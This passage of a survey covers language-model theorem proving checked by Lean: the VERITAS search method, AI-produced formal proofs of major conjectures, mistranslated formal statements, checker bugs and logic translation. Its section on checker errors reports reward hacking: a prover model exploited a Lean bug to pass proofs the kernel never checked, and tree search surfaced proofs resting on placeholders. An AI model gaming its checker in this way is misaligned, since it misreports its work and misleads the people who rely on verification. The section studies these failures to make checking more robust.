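These systems mostly use the checker's output as a pass or a fail. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that also uses Lean's error messages and needs no training. A general language model first writes five complete proofs of a theorem. If Lean accepts one, the program stops. Otherwise, it starts a tree search from whatever Lean accepted in the failed attempts.

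One of their examples is to prove that any whole number above 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. Five attempts assume that *n* is below 64, write it as *x*² and *t*³, and try to show that *x* < 8 and *t* < 4, which would leave only a few cases to check. All five failed at *t* < 4 because the automatic tactic couldn't prove it. Lean had accepted everything up to *x* < 8, so the program stored those steps as a state in the tree, along with the goal Lean printed there. The language model then received the failed line and its error message. It proved the missing bound by showing that *t* ≥ 4 would make *t*³ at least 64, and Lean accepted the finished proof.

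Each round of the tree search has four parts:

1. The program selects a state.
2. The language model, in a role that Acharya and colleagues call the Tactician, writes six ways to finish the proof from there. Its input includes earlier failures and a list of possibly relevant theorems from Lean's mathematical library.
3. Lean checks all six. For each failure, the program replaces the faulty step with a fixed list of automatic tactics and checks again.
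4. The accepted beginnings of failed proofs become new states, and a Critic, the same language model with a different prompt, estimates the chance that a few more steps would finish each one.

The Critic's estimate does the job of a step verifier's score, but it concerns whether a state is promising, since Lean has already settled whether its steps are valid. The program drops a state if the estimate is below 0.05. For the rest, it combines the estimate with a bonus for neglected options. Starting at the root, it compares expanding the current state with moving to one of the states below it:

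expand here: *V* + 0.7 × √(ln(*n* + 1) / (1 + *e*))

move to a child: *V*′ + 0.7 × √(ln(*n* + 1) / (1 + *n*′))

*V* and *V*′ are the estimates for the current state and the child, *n* and *n*′ are the numbers of visits to each, and *e* is the number of times the program has expanded the current state. With invented numbers, the bonus works like this:

| Option | Critic's estimate | Times tried | Score | Score after another visit to child A |
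|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the current state | 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Move to child A | 0.8 | 3 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Move to child B | 0.3 | 0 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

The program tries A again, then tries B even though the Critic gave it a low score. A moderate scoring error therefore makes the program try a good state later but doesn't exclude it.

Acharya and colleagues tested VERITAS on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics in Lean, using two inexpensive models. They also rebuilt three earlier ways of using a proof checker in the same setup. The costs cover only the search after the first five attempts.

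| Method | Solved, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Search cost | Solved, GPT-6 Luna | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five whole proofs | 175 | – | 149 | – |
| Proof sketches with automatic gap filling | 177 | $1.87 | 153 | $2.69 |
| Repeated attempts with written reflection | 205 | $2.48 | 186 | $2.85 |
| One tactic at a time, with backtracking | 209 | $2.32 | 193 | $3.47 |
| VERITAS | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |

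VERITAS solved 86.9% of the problems with one model and 82.8% with the other. With Haiku, it solved three more problems than the tactic-by-tactic method, which is within noise, but its cost was clearly lower. On 55 harder combinatorics problems, it raised the number Haiku solved from 10 to 17.

Removing parts of the system shows where the gain came from:

| Version | Solved, Haiku | Search cost | Solved, Luna | Search cost |
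|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |
| No Critic | 213 | $1.08 | 207 | $1.72 |
| No error messages for the Tactician | 208 | $0.63 | 197 | $1.54 |
| One round of search | 204 | $0.24 | 189 | $0.42 |

Most of the additional proofs came from the first round. The program found 10 of Haiku's and 17 of Luna's by repairing the original failures, without any new output from the language model.

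The Critic saved money but may have reduced the number of theorems proved. Before the tree search, it also estimated the chance of solving each remaining theorem. Any theorem below 0.1 got two rounds instead of ten, which accounted for much of the saving. These estimates were quite good. Across the two models, VERITAS solved 3 of the 52 low-rated cases, compared with 60 of the 84 others. Without the Critic, it proved one more theorem with Haiku and five more with Luna. Repeated runs of the full system differed by up to two theorems, so the Haiku difference means little, but the Luna difference is more likely to be real.

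The Critic also marked 9 theorems as false with Haiku and 12 with Luna, and VERITAS then proved one of them. This mistake did no harm because Lean's check, not the Critic's judgment, determined whether the proof was accepted. In NLProofS, a scoring error can change which proof the user receives.

### Major results with checked proofs

The same division of labor now applies to research mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, posed in 1991, says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for brief periods, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. DoNews (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that OpenAI's model produced the proof on October 18 and that OpenAI had a Lean version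 the next day. OpenAI published both. A kernel can confirm a theorem without helping anyone see why it is true, and OpenAI describes manuscripts like this one as raw data that experts still have to turn into understanding.

A formal proof establishes only the statement it proves, as a result from early December shows. OpenAI proved in Lean that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also matches it under smooth maps, so one exception is enough to refute it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean theorem covers the existence of one exception, while six accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many. The Lean proof also uses a different method from the main paper to tell the spaces apart. The kernel's acceptance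 therefore doesn't verify the main paper's argument or the stronger results.

Formal proofs are also catching errors in older mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the AI company Anthropic formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November it could do so in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and in the process found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

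### When the formal statement is wrong

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a person who misreads the statement will misread the result. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42% of them and notes that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

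Formal statements sometimes differ from the problems they are meant to express. In a well-known case from 2025, the Lean prover Aristotle found an easy proof of the formal version of Paul Erdős's Problem 124 because that version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until then. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) use the case in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* to argue that provers are also good at exposing faulty statements.

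Programs that searched for faults in five collections of Lean problems, which exist in 13 versions with about 10,000 entries in total, found 398 defects that Lean could confirm, such as statements with a counterexample or with contradictory assumptions. Half of these came from one collection that had written its problems as axioms, so a prover could "prove" a problem just by citing it. In FormalMath, the largest collection, the programs confirmed 141 defects among 5,560 problems, or roughly one for every 40. This is a lower bound on translation errors, because a statement can be provable and consistent but still differ in meaning from the original.

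Some errors come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and division by zero as 0. A translator who uses natural numbers where the problem needs integers can therefore change the problem's meaning without warning. Other errors come from the source. One source swapped *x* and *u* when it gave the solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* by the formula *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. The formula fails for the solution *x* = 0, *y* = 1, because its left side is then √3, which isn't a power of 2 + √3.

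A faulty statement can also make a prover look worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one then solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two.

When a formal checker verifies the proof, people only have to check the statement, which is usually faster than checking the proof themselves. But the statement may rest on many definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning. For the Poincaré result, people would need to confirm that the Lean definitions of a sphere and a smooth map are the usual ones.

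### When the checker is wrong

Until version 4.20, Lean had a bug that let the "apply?" tactic report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning to prove theorems, used this bug in at least three of its published proofs.

A larger search can find more such loopholes, just as it finds more of a learned verifier's mistakes. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) compares plain sampling of whole proofs with a tree search on 659 problems. An audit used Lean to list the axioms behind each accepted proof and removed any proof that relied on the placeholder for unfinished work. At the smaller budget, it removed 4 proofs from plain sampling and 11 from tree search. At the larger budget, it removed 8 and 19. Plain sampling seemed to solve 18 problems at that budget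 before the audit, so nearly half of its successes were false.

These bugs were in the software around the kernel, but the kernel has also had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about sequences of whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain data types. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which anything follows, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, the release notes for Lean (2026) listed three more ways to prove "False", all found with help from OpenAI's internal models.

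All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they were unlikely to affect mathematicians writing ordinary proofs. The risk is greater with a prover that is rewarded for accepted proofs, because training can reinforce an exploit even if nobody intended it.

A second, independently written checker helps, but not always. Nanoda, one such checker, did not have the July bug. But according to Lean's July notes, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Nanoda also accepted the false proof from one of the September bugs. The chance that two checkers both fail on an ordinary proof may be tiny, but a search for proofs that both accept can find cases where both are wrong.

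Bugs can also make the display misleading. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct because of a bug in how it handled pieces of text. The kernel's logic was not at fault, but a user who relied on the check marks would not have known the proof was wrong.

Formal checkers are still much easier to correct than learned verifiers. Developers can fix a bug in the kernel and recheck every old proof with the corrected version. A process reward model that overrates a certain kind of argument has no single faulty line to fix, and retraining it may introduce new mistakes.

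### Translating ordinary sentences into logic

A program could try to bring the same certainty to proofs in English by translating each step into logic and checking the result. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* does this with a solver. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes ProofNet++, which translates a model's mathematical reasoning into formal proof trees and returns the checker's errors to the model for correction.

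This works well for RuleTaker's sentences. "Bob is big" and "big people are rough" have an obvious translation, and "Bob is rough" follows from it. Science sentences are harder because they often leave out words such as "all" and "some":

| Premise | Translation | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy is used for heating buildings | All buildings | Energy is used for heating homes | Yes |
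| Energy is used for heating buildings | Some buildings | Energy is used for heating homes | No |
| Human activity can harm an ecosystem | All human activities do | Planting trees harms an ecosystem | Yes |
| Human activity can harm an ecosystem | Some human activities do | Planting trees harms an ecosystem | No |

The translator has to choose "all" for the buildings and "some" for the human activities to get the results a sensible reader would want. If it chooses "some" for the buildings, the checker rejects a good step, and if it chooses "all" for the activities, the checker accepts a bad one. The checker works correctly in both cases, so the learned component that could cause a false acceptance is now the translator instead of the verifier.

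Training can teach the translator to add assumptions that the original text doesn't state. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* trains its translator to make EntailmentBank's conclusions derivable, but some of those conclusions, such as the one about soil erosion, don't strictly follow from their premises. A translation that makes such a conclusion derivable has to add the missing assumption, perhaps in a symbol that a reader wouldn't think to question.

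Asking another model to check the translation is not yet reliable, even in mathematics, where terms have exact definitions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems with their Lean versions and asked it to look for six types of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It was poor at spotting mistranslated premises and goals, with an F1 score of 0.15, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did little better, at 0.18. Both models are older than the ones that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, so current models may well do better.

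Some everyday reasoning is hard to translate into formal logic even when every word is clear. Under the standard translation of "if" into classical logic, the premises of Adams's election example imply that Smith will retire if Smith dies before the vote, and a proof checker would accept this. A translator could avoid the problem by adding "unless Smith has died" to the premise that Smith will retire if Brown wins, but only after identifying that exception. Words such as "usually" are also hard to translate. If shells are usually hard and hard things usually sink, it doesn't follow that shells usually sink, because the hard things that float might be shells. The inference becomes valid if the translator drops "usually", but preserving the word's meaning requires a logic of probabilities and also figures that the sentences don't supply.
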